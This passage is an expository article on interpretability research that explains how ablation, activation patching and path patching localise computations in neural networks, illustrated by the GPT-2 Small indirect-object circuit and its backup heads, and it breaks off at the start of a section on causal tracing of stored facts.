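# Locating computations inside neural networks, and what this shows about the causes of their outputs

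## Where a computation happens, and how interventions test it

A neural network turns an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic, using numbers called weights. Large networks have billions of weights, and a training procedure sets them automatically. Engineers choose the network's layout and training data, but nobody writes down the steps it takes to get from a question to an answer. Interpretability research tries to recover those steps. Much of this work is localisation, which means assigning a computation, or one step of it, to particular parts of the network.

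If a few parts of a language model cause it to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then changing those parts should change the completion, and anyone who wants to correct or remove a behaviour knows where to start. Researchers test this causal claim with interventions, in which they overwrite some of the network's internal numbers while it runs and record what happens to the output. The design of the experiment strongly affects what it proves.

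### Marr's levels and the question of where

In 1982, David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued that understanding an information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels, a scheme many people in the field still use. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the parts that carry out those steps. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains the levels using Marr's example of a supermarket cash register. The register computes addition. It could add decimal digits, starting from the right and carrying when a column exceeds nine, or it could add binary digits. Either procedure could run on mechanical parts or on a silicon chip. Explaining a system at one level therefore leaves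 the other levels largely open.

The philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applied the scheme to machine learning and matched its levels, in order, to the questions "what and why", "how" and "where". Different people need different answers. A bank clerk who runs loan applications through a program needs to know what to type in and what comes out. A regulator needs to know whether a foreign place of birth raises the risk score. Both can find out from the inputs, the outputs and what these refer to in the world, without looking inside the program. The engineers who maintain the program do have to look inside. Zednik is interested in the "where" question for a practical reason, which is that an engineer who knows which part carries out a step can change the whole system's behaviour by replacing or removing that part.

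Zednik's "where" questions are about physical parts. His examples include the special-purpose chips that run the vision networks of some self-driving cars, recovering data from a car's computer after a fatal accident, and the country where a cloud provider keeps someone's records. Most networks run on ordinary processors, where no transistor is dedicated to a particular neuron. On Zednik's account, finding the units that respond to some feature also answers a where question when those units are few and sit in hardware built to match the network.

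Later writers applied the implementation level to the network itself rather than to the chip. A paper by He and colleagues lists units, attention heads, weights and layers as the subjects of implementation-level research. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places artificial neurons, circuits and activation patching at the same level. The network in this sense is a mathematical object. An attention head, for example, is a set of matrices, and splitting it across several processors does not change what the network computes.

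A strict philosopher of science could object that heads and layers are not parts of a mechanism, because a full mechanistic explanation has to name physical components. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, answers that a network is a mathematically defined system that approximately describes a physical one, so an account of its heads and layers is a "mechanism sketch" that deliberately omits some of the structure. This answer seems good enough for testing causal claims, since overwriting a head's output changes the network's output whatever machine it runs on. A drawback is that the boundaries between a network's parts are harder to identify than those between physical components, because the same list of activations can be divided up in more than one way, and researchers disagree over which units are the right ones.

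### Steps and parts

The vocabulary of localisation comes from the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, whose 1993 book *Discovering Complexity* describes how biologists and psychologists analyse complicated systems. Decomposition breaks what a system does into smaller operations, and localisation then assigns each operation to a part that performs it. Rabiza adds that a system can be decomposed by function, into the roles its parts play, or by structure, into the parts themselves, and that a good explanation ends by joining the two. Localisation also requires anyone who says that a system performs a sub-operation to give some demonstration that something inside it does so.

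Matching the steps of an algorithm to the parts of a system is difficult because they need not correspond one to one. A mechanical cash register may have a separate wheel for each column of digits, so that "add the tens" happens in one identifiable place. A chip may run the same algorithm by passing each column in turn through one small adding circuit, so it has no separate place for the tens. A single step can also be spread over many parts. Bechtel and Richardson warned against expecting simple one-to-one mappings. Zednik takes up the warning and points out that the boundaries between the elements of a cognitive model often cut across the boundaries between physical structures in the brain. Neural networks are much the same. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), their neurons, weights and attention heads often don't match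 any single meaningful role.

Failing to find a single component that performs a step is thus weak evidence that the network never performs it. A successful search is also limited, because, as He and colleagues caution, a component's role may change with the task and context. A label that fits it on one kind of sentence may not fit it on another.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so later layers receive the sum of everything earlier layers added.

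A typical layer has two blocks. The first contains several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head divides its attention among that position and the earlier ones, then copies information from those with large shares. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. The second block, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It contains neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function to produce a single number.

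Researchers also work with units that the architecture does not mark out, such as directions. A direction is a weighted combination of many activations, *d* = α·*a*₁ + β·*a*₂ + …, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the values of single neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the coefficients α and β are not in the network, so researchers have to find them, usually by training a second, smaller model. A researcher can test every layer, head and neuron one by one, but not every direction, because there are infinitely many.

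Once training ends, a network's weights stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers that its components produce while it processes one particular input. Overwriting an activation therefore affects only that run, while editing a weight affects every run that uses it.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. To study one choice, researchers usually take the logit difference, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Since the residual stream is a sum, each component's output raises or lowers this difference by some amount, apart from a rescaling step. The logit difference is therefore a natural measure of each component's contribution.

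### Reading a network and changing it

One way to find out where a network handles a property of its input is to record a layer's activations on many inputs and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from them. Zednik describes a study by Hupkes and colleagues of networks that had learned to evaluate nested sums such as (5−((2−3)+7)). A network might work out each bracket when it closes, in which case it should hold −1 just after reading the 3. Or it might keep a running total and flip signs as it goes, in which case it should hold 6. The researchers compared the outputs of probes trained on the networks' activations with both predictions, and the running total fitted better.

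A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made this objection early, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, arguing that a representation may contain some information by coincidence while the network's predictions depend on something else. They add that a probe may detect a property that merely accompanies the one of interest, and that a sufficiently flexible probe may carry out the computation itself, so that the researcher credits the network with the probe's work. Zednik objects that probe results have little practical use, since it is unclear how they could help anyone change the system's behaviour.

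Probes can still suggest where to look, but only a change to the network can show that a component matters to the output. The oldest such change is removal. Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from the abilities people lose when it is damaged. They trust the inference more when they find a double dissociation, where damage to one region impairs language but not navigation, say, and damage to another does the reverse. The equivalent for networks is ablation. The experimenter runs the network on an input and records the score, then runs it again on the same input with one component's output overwritten, and compares the two scores. The replacement value may be zero, the component's average output over a large set of inputs, or its output on an unrelated input.

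Ablation takes little compute but is imprecise. Zero has no special meaning for most components, so setting one to zero may feed later layers a pattern that never occurred in training, and the output may collapse for reasons unrelated to the task. Using an average instead is a little safer. The larger problem is that ablation removes all the information a component carries at once, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect that the sentence is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. If ablating a layer ruins the answer, the layer may have processed any of these.

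### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with the same component's activation from another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the basic procedure, which needs two prompts that differ in one respect.

1. Run the network on the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. The model answers "Paris".
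2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the score. The model answers "Rome".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but when the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the saved one from step 1. Let the rest of the network continue as usual.
4. Compare the outputs, and repeat for every other component of interest.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries something that tells the two landmarks apart and that the rest of the network uses. Researchers report the size of the movement on a normalised scale:

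effect = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

Suppose the score is the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", and that it is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. Patching one attention head raises the corrupted score to 2. The effect is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75, so patching this head alone restores three quarters of the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The effect can fall outside this range, as it can under the definition in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024). A patch that took the score to 5 would give 1.125, and one that took it to −5 would give −0.125, because it pushed the model further towards the wrong answer.

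A patch can produce a large effect under this formula without restoring any knowledge about the Eiffel Tower. Suppose a patch damages the model so that it gives "Paris" and "Rome" the same logit. The score is then 0 and the effect is (0 + 4)/8 = 0.5, only because the patch removed the model's preference for the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about false positives of this kind and advise also checking the logits of the individual answers.

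They still prefer the logit difference to probabilities, which distort effects in a different way. A component that adds 2 to a token's logit multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4. This raises a probability of 0.2% to nearly 1.5%, and a probability of 50% to 88%. The component makes the same contribution both times, but a researcher who plots probabilities would call it negligible in the first case and decisive in the second.

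The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence picks out components that track the language, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" picks out those that select which fact to recall. Patching misses components that behave identically on both prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on them. For example, a patch between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden will miss whatever part of the network detects that the question concerns a political leader. A patching result therefore describes only a difference between two prompts, or two sets of prompts, and supports no conclusion about other inputs.

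The way the prompt is corrupted can affect which locations patching finds, so a location that appears under only one kind of corruption is somewhat suspect. Some experimenters swap the key words for similar ones, as above, while others add random noise to the vectors of those words. Zhang and Nanda tried both on factual questions with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model from 2019, patching groups of five neighbouring MLP blocks. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which nearly vanished with swapped words. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher under noise. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur on real text, and they recommend swapping. However, they don't claim that the noise results are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping gave the sharper peak.

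Patching one component also alters everything downstream of it, so a large effect does not show which route the component acts through. Path patching isolates one route by sending the new value to only one chosen receiver, while every other component still gets the old value. It can distinguish a head that influences the answer directly from one that acts through another head.

### Restoring and corrupting

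The procedure above copies clean activations into the corrupted run to find which ones restore the behaviour. An experimenter can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run to find which ones break it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these methods denoising and noising, though restoring and corrupting are plainer words. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component, despite their apparent symmetry.

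An imaginary network has three components, A, B and C. A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run. C takes its input from A and B and determines the output, which is correct when C is on. In one version of the network, C turns on if either A or B is on, and in another, only if both are. An experimenter now patches A alone.

| Patch | C = A OR B | C = A AND B |
|---|---|---|
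| Restore A in the corrupted run | A on, B off: output recovers | A on, B off: nothing changes |
| Corrupt A in the clean run | A off, B on: nothing changes | A off, B on: output breaks |

Patching B instead gives the same results, and patching C has a full effect in every case. Experimenters who make no mistakes can therefore reach different conclusions depending on which intervention they use. Under OR, an experimenter who only restores components will find all three, while one who only corrupts them will find C and conclude that A and B do not matter. Under AND, an experimenter has to corrupt components to find all three, because restoring them one at a time identifies only C.

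Restoring a component's clean activation in an otherwise corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Corrupting its activation in an otherwise clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. If either of two components, A or B, can produce the behaviour alone (OR), A is sufficient but not necessary. If the behaviour requires both (AND), A is necessary but not sufficient.

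A late component can be sufficient to restore a behaviour even when it is only a small part of the circuit that produces it. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Corrupting shows that the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words are all necessary, but restoring finds only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation was computed from the head's output in the clean run, so restoring the neuron also restores the head's contribution. Restoring therefore finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points through which the relevant information passes.

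Both gates have counterparts in real transformers. Two heads behave like AND when the later one depends on the earlier one. Redundant components behave like OR. The best-known example is in GPT-2 Small, where backup heads take over choosing a name when an experimenter disables the heads that normally do it. Such self-repair makes important components look minor under ablation. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the ablation showed only the remaining 30%.

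Patching several components together can address this, since corrupting both A and B breaks the OR network. But a set of *n* components has 2ⁿ subsets, too many to test when *n* is large. In practice, researchers patch components one at a time to form a guess about the circuit, then corrupt everything outside the guessed circuit at once to see whether the behaviour survives.

### Causal mediation analysis

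Activation patching draws on earlier work on causation in medicine and philosophy. In 1992 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, and in 2001 the computer scientist Judea Pearl, worked out how to split a treatment's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. In Pearl's example, a drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The drug therefore has both a direct effect and an indirect effect through aspirin, and simply comparing treated and untreated patients mixes the two.

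Vig and colleagues brought this analysis to language models in 2020. In their setup, the input text was the treatment, single neurons and attention heads were possible mediators, and gender bias was the outcome. Given "The nurse said that", their example model assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect of the replacement is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 92.6.

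They then split this effect into direct and indirect parts for each neuron. For the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the neuron at the value it had for "nurse". For the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set the neuron to the value it would have had for "man". This second operation is the same as activation patching. Mueller and colleagues write its effect in general form as the output measure with the mediator at its natural value, minus the same measure after an experimenter has set the mediator to another value.

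Relatively few components accounted for much of the bias effect. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total, which surprised the researchers because nothing guarantees this in a nonlinear system. Researchers can run a network on the same sentence with and without an intervention and keep everything else exactly equal. A doctor can't see how the same patient would have fared without a drug, and has to compare groups and hope they are alike. Causal claims about networks can therefore be much firmer than most causal claims about people.

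Even with firm measurements, people can disagree about what to call a cause. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event depends causally on another if it would have happened given the other and would not have happened without it. By this definition, the output of the OR network in the clean run depends on neither A nor B, because removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged. The indirect effect of each is zero, although together they account for the whole output. Philosophers call a related puzzle preemption, in which a backup cause acts only if the first one fails. Mueller and colleagues apply the word to attention heads that begin to matter only after an experimenter has removed an earlier one.

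## Attention heads that choose a name in GPT-2 Small

Researchers studying a single grammatical task discovered attention heads that matter only after an experimenter removes others. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how GPT-2 Small finishes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". The researchers wanted to find which of the model's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) produce this answer, and how.

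The team generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Each prompt had two names, one of which appeared twice. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

### The algorithm and its heads

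Three steps are enough to solve the task:

1. Find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 Small does roughly this, and attributed it to 26 heads in seven classes. In their numbering, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
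|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", copy information about the "John" just before it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went", the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
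| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute mainly after the name movers have been knocked out |

The first three classes detect the repetition, the S-inhibition heads discard the repeated name, and the name movers output the other one. The negative name movers are not part of this algorithm. Wang and colleagues guess that they keep the model from being too confident, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

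### Path patching, from the output backwards

To work out how the heads divide the task, the team devised path patching, the method from the previous section that isolates the effect one head (the sender) has through one chosen receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, or the query, key or value input of a later head. At each position, a head compares a query with the keys from that position and earlier ones to determine how it divides its attention. The values determine what it copies.

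Each original prompt had a partner built from the same template but with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Simon gave a drink to". No name repeated in the partner, so it had no single right answer.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from the partner prompt and holding every other head at its original output. The MLPs recompute as usual. The sender's change can now reach the receiver only directly or through MLPs. Save the input that the receiver would get.
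3. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver's input with the saved one, and let everything after it recompute. Record the change in logit difference.

A large drop means the answer depends on something the sender passes to the receiver. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later turned the method into a general formalism for localisation claims.

Wang and colleagues first patched each head's direct path to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three heads, which favoured the right answer, gave it 59% of their attention on average. To test whether these heads copy whatever they attend to, the team passed the vectors of many names through each head's weights, as if the head attended only to that name. The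 name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The name movers must somehow attend to "Mary" and ignore "John", so the team next took their queries as the receiver. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 mattered, and patching all four together moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". These four S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John". They could be passing on a name to avoid or a place to avoid. To separate the two, the researchers built altered sentences in which the name, the place or both pointed to the wrong person, then copied the four heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 with the wrong name, to −0.99 with the wrong place and to −3.16 with both. One formula fits all six combinations they tried, with a mean error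 of 7% of the baseline:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × *place* + 0.99 × *name*

Here *place* is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is inverted, and *name* is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted one. The heads therefore work largely by passing on a pointer to a position in the sentence, so the model mostly avoids the position where the first John was, and only secondarily the name John.

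The team traced the place signal back to the duplicate token and induction heads, which act at the second "John". Induction heads, known from earlier work, continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, they find B when A appears again. They rely on previous token heads to record, at B's position, that A came before it. Patching the duplicate token and induction heads with altered places produced at least 88% of the drop seen when patching the S-inhibition heads, while altering the repeated name alone produced less than 8%.

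Some of this account rests on attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues list checks they didn't have time for, such as confirming from the weights that the duplicate token heads detect matches. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which uses the weights to trace connections between GPT-2's heads without running any prompts, supports one of the proposed connections. It ranks head 4.11 as the strongest previous-token input to every induction head. It also places all the induction heads and two of the three name movers in the same group of 30 connected heads.

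### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A plausible explanation of what the 26 heads do could still be wrong or incomplete, so the team defined three tests. Let *M* be the whole model and *C* the circuit. *F*(*C*) is the mean logit difference after knocking out every head outside *C*, which means replacing each head's output with its average over the three-name prompts. These averages keep whatever the prompts have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, but remove information about which name it is.

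A circuit is faithful if it performs like the full model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit is usually described as recovering 87% of the behaviour. But the team left all the MLPs running alongside the circuit's heads. When they knocked out every MLP after the first layer's, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the heads do not perform the task without the later MLPs.

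A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses. A faithful circuit can be incomplete if the model has two alternative routes, like the OR network in the previous section, and the circuit includes only one. The test is to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the model and check that they still behave alike, so |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit. There are too many sets to try them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search, which added heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09. That is 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit clearly fails the hardest test. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

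A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. The test for each head *v* is whether there is some set *K* of other heads such that, once *K* is removed, also removing *v* noticeably changes the circuit's score. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads removed, also removing 8.10 cut the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, a change equal to 22% of the full model's score. Every head passed, but the threshold was low enough that the backup head 11.9 passed with a change of only 0.04, about 1%.

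Faithfulness alone is weak evidence for a circuit, as a smaller comparison circuit shows. This circuit had 13 heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others. Its performance differed from the model's by only 0.1, a smaller gap than that of the full 26-head circuit. But removing random sets of its heads from both the circuit and the model was enough to show that it was incomplete.

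### Backup heads and self-repair

To check whether they had missed any copies of the name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found other heads writing the answer directly. Head 10.7, which normally lowers the logit for "Mary", now raised it slightly.

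The researchers labelled eight of the newly influential heads as backups, using a cut-off they called arbitrary. Four resembled name movers. Of the others, two attended equally to both names, one preferred the first "John", and one attended to the second "John" and lowered the score for that name. The researchers suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might favour networks with spare heads.

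McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a language model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers respond to the change. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation removes the layer's output and may also disrupt later layers.

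After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

A small drop after ablation is thus weak evidence that a component did little. If a head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and later components add back 2.1 when it is removed, the measured drop is 0.9. The error can be largest for the most important components, which McGrath and colleagues suggest are more likely to withstand ablation.

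Both studies looked at narrow kinds of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models running on ordinary text. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it overshot, so that the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the rescaling step just before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies whatever is left, and this part of the repair doesn't require another component to take over the head's job.

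Part of the effect in GPT-2 Small occurs because knocking out the name movers also removes much of the negative name movers' counteracting effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that the negative name movers attend to "Mary" because of what the name movers have already written. When the experimenters replaced this input to the negative name movers with the corresponding input from the three-name prompts, the gap between their attention to "Mary" and to "John" shrank almost to zero (0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10).

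Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend this explanation to most of the backups. Instead of deleting name movers 9.6 and 9.9, they gradually shifted the heads' outputs from the normal value (a dose of +1) through a neutral midpoint (0) to the value for the same sentence with the names exchanged (−1). If a backup switches on when the name movers fail, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. But a straight line, contribution = *own* + *γ* × dose, fit seven of the ten circuit heads in the later layers well. The slope *γ* was negative for all seven, so these heads oppose the name movers' signal in proportion to its strength, even in the undamaged model, and ablating the name movers only removes that opposition.

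That account has gaps. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times steeper than any other, while the documented backups 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded. The extra doses used to check the lines also fell between those used to fit them, so they cannot rule out a gentle curve.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, keep the older view that the backup heads are dormant. On their prompts, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, but removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They then ranked every head by how much the effect of removing it grew once the name movers were gone. A documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but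 did not reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing. Adding the top-ranked heads to a circuit that lacked them cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

The two papers disagree less than their different terms make it seem. A head that contributes almost nothing in the intact model, and steadily more as the name movers weaken, would look like a backup in one experiment and a counterweight in the other. Either way, an experimenter who ablates heads one at a time will miss it.

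### The faithfulness score and the ablation method

The figure of 87% also depends on how the experimenter removes the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, tested the same circuit in different ways. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but had ablated whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when connections were kept only at the token positions specified in the circuit. A score that high is also a failure, because it means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

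The score fell when outputs were replaced with those from a single three-name prompt instead of an average over many, and when ablation was applied at every token position. It rose when the average covered more three-name prompts, and when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…").

The circuit's score, its logit difference as a percentage of the model's, also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely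 between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

Ahmad and colleagues offer one reason for such variation. A head's average output is neutral between the two names over the whole set of prompts, but not on each prompt. Head 9.6's average output fell outside the range between its normal and name-swapped values on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. The same ablation is therefore mild on some prompts and extreme on others.

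Some of these choices have no correct answer because they define what the circuit is supposed to do. Setting heads' outputs to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit tested that way must include the parts that compute it. Replacing the outputs with averages supplies that information, so the circuit need not compute it. Miller and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to call a circuit the best for a set of prompts without stating the ablation method. The choice also affects automated circuit search, because search programs typically optimise these scores.

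### Other prompts and other models

Wang and colleagues tested a prediction of their three-step algorithm. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead left errors at 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. The team concedes that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

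The model still got most of them right, which the algorithm doesn't explain. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the model and the published circuit on prompts that mention "Mary" two or three times. (Their sentences differ from Wang's, and the model did better on them.)

| Mentions of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
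|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

When both names repeat, the circuit hardly deteriorates while the full model does, because of how the test ablates connections. Only "John" repeats in the original prompts, so the circuit includes input connections to its duplicate-detecting heads only at the second "John". The test ablates all the others, including those that would detect the second "Mary", so the circuit always discards "John". In the full model, head 8.6 splits its attention between the two repeated names, and the answer becomes less certain.

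Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the changed prompts and recovered every head in the original circuit. The new circuits shared 92% and 85% of their connections with the original, and the differences were extra connections from the additional words. The list of heads therefore generalised better than the algorithm used to explain them.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits that a search program had found on different versions of the task. Circuits from every version scored higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern with the hand-made circuit.

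A circuit can also agree with the model on most prompts without explaining the model's errors. GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on 640 of the 60,000 prompts used in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026). A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on almost 99% of the prompts but explain none of its errors.

Other models solve the same task with different parts. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), the experimenters patched heads between two prompts differing only in which name repeats, and looked for the smallest set that switched the answer. In GPT-2 Small, the best single head scored 0.073 and the best pair 0.466, and reaching the threshold of 0.9 took three heads. At a threshold of 0.95, GPT-2 Small needed four heads among the sets they searched, while five models of the same design, trained from different random starting points, needed two or three.

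DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2, has no layers 9 to 11, where GPT-2 Small's name movers are. According to *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), it loses the name circuit entirely but still writes fluent text.

Models may have more in common at a finer scale. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes small sets of directions in the activations of six models, including GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1, that reverse the chosen name when an experimenter changes them. However, patching directions can also produce false positives. The models also differed in where removing the directions disrupted the answer. Removing them at the second mention of the repeated name reduced GPT-2 Small's score to 0.52, close to the chance level of 0.5, but removing the smallest such sets left the other five models at 0.76 to 0.88.

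### The causal claim and its inputs

The best-supported causal claim explains why GPT-2 Small chooses "Mary" over "John" on two-name prompts built from these templates. The model does this largely because heads acting at the second "John" signal where that name appeared before, and the S-inhibition heads use this signal to make the name movers attend less to that name. Reversing the signals in the S-inhibition heads reverses the choice, and this evidence doesn't depend on any faithfulness score. The stronger claim that these 26 heads are the whole mechanism fails the completeness test. The circuit also doesn't explain why the model expects a name at all, since the ablations left that information in place. On prompts with two repeated names, the model uses the same heads but not the same three-step algorithm, and the search for a circuit has to be repeated for any other model.

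## Facts located in middle layers, and whether editing there works best

The prompt that GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary" already contains the name, so the model's heads only have to pick it out and copy it. But to complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", a model must have learned the connection in training and stored it somewhere in its weights. An engineer who knew where a fact was stored could correct it if it was false or outdated, without retraining the model.

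In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing to propose where a model stores facts, then tested the proposal by rewriting facts there with a second method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Causal tracing identifies fairly consistent locations, and ROME changes what a model says, but the traced locations turn out to be a poor guide to where an edit will succeed.

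### Causal tracing

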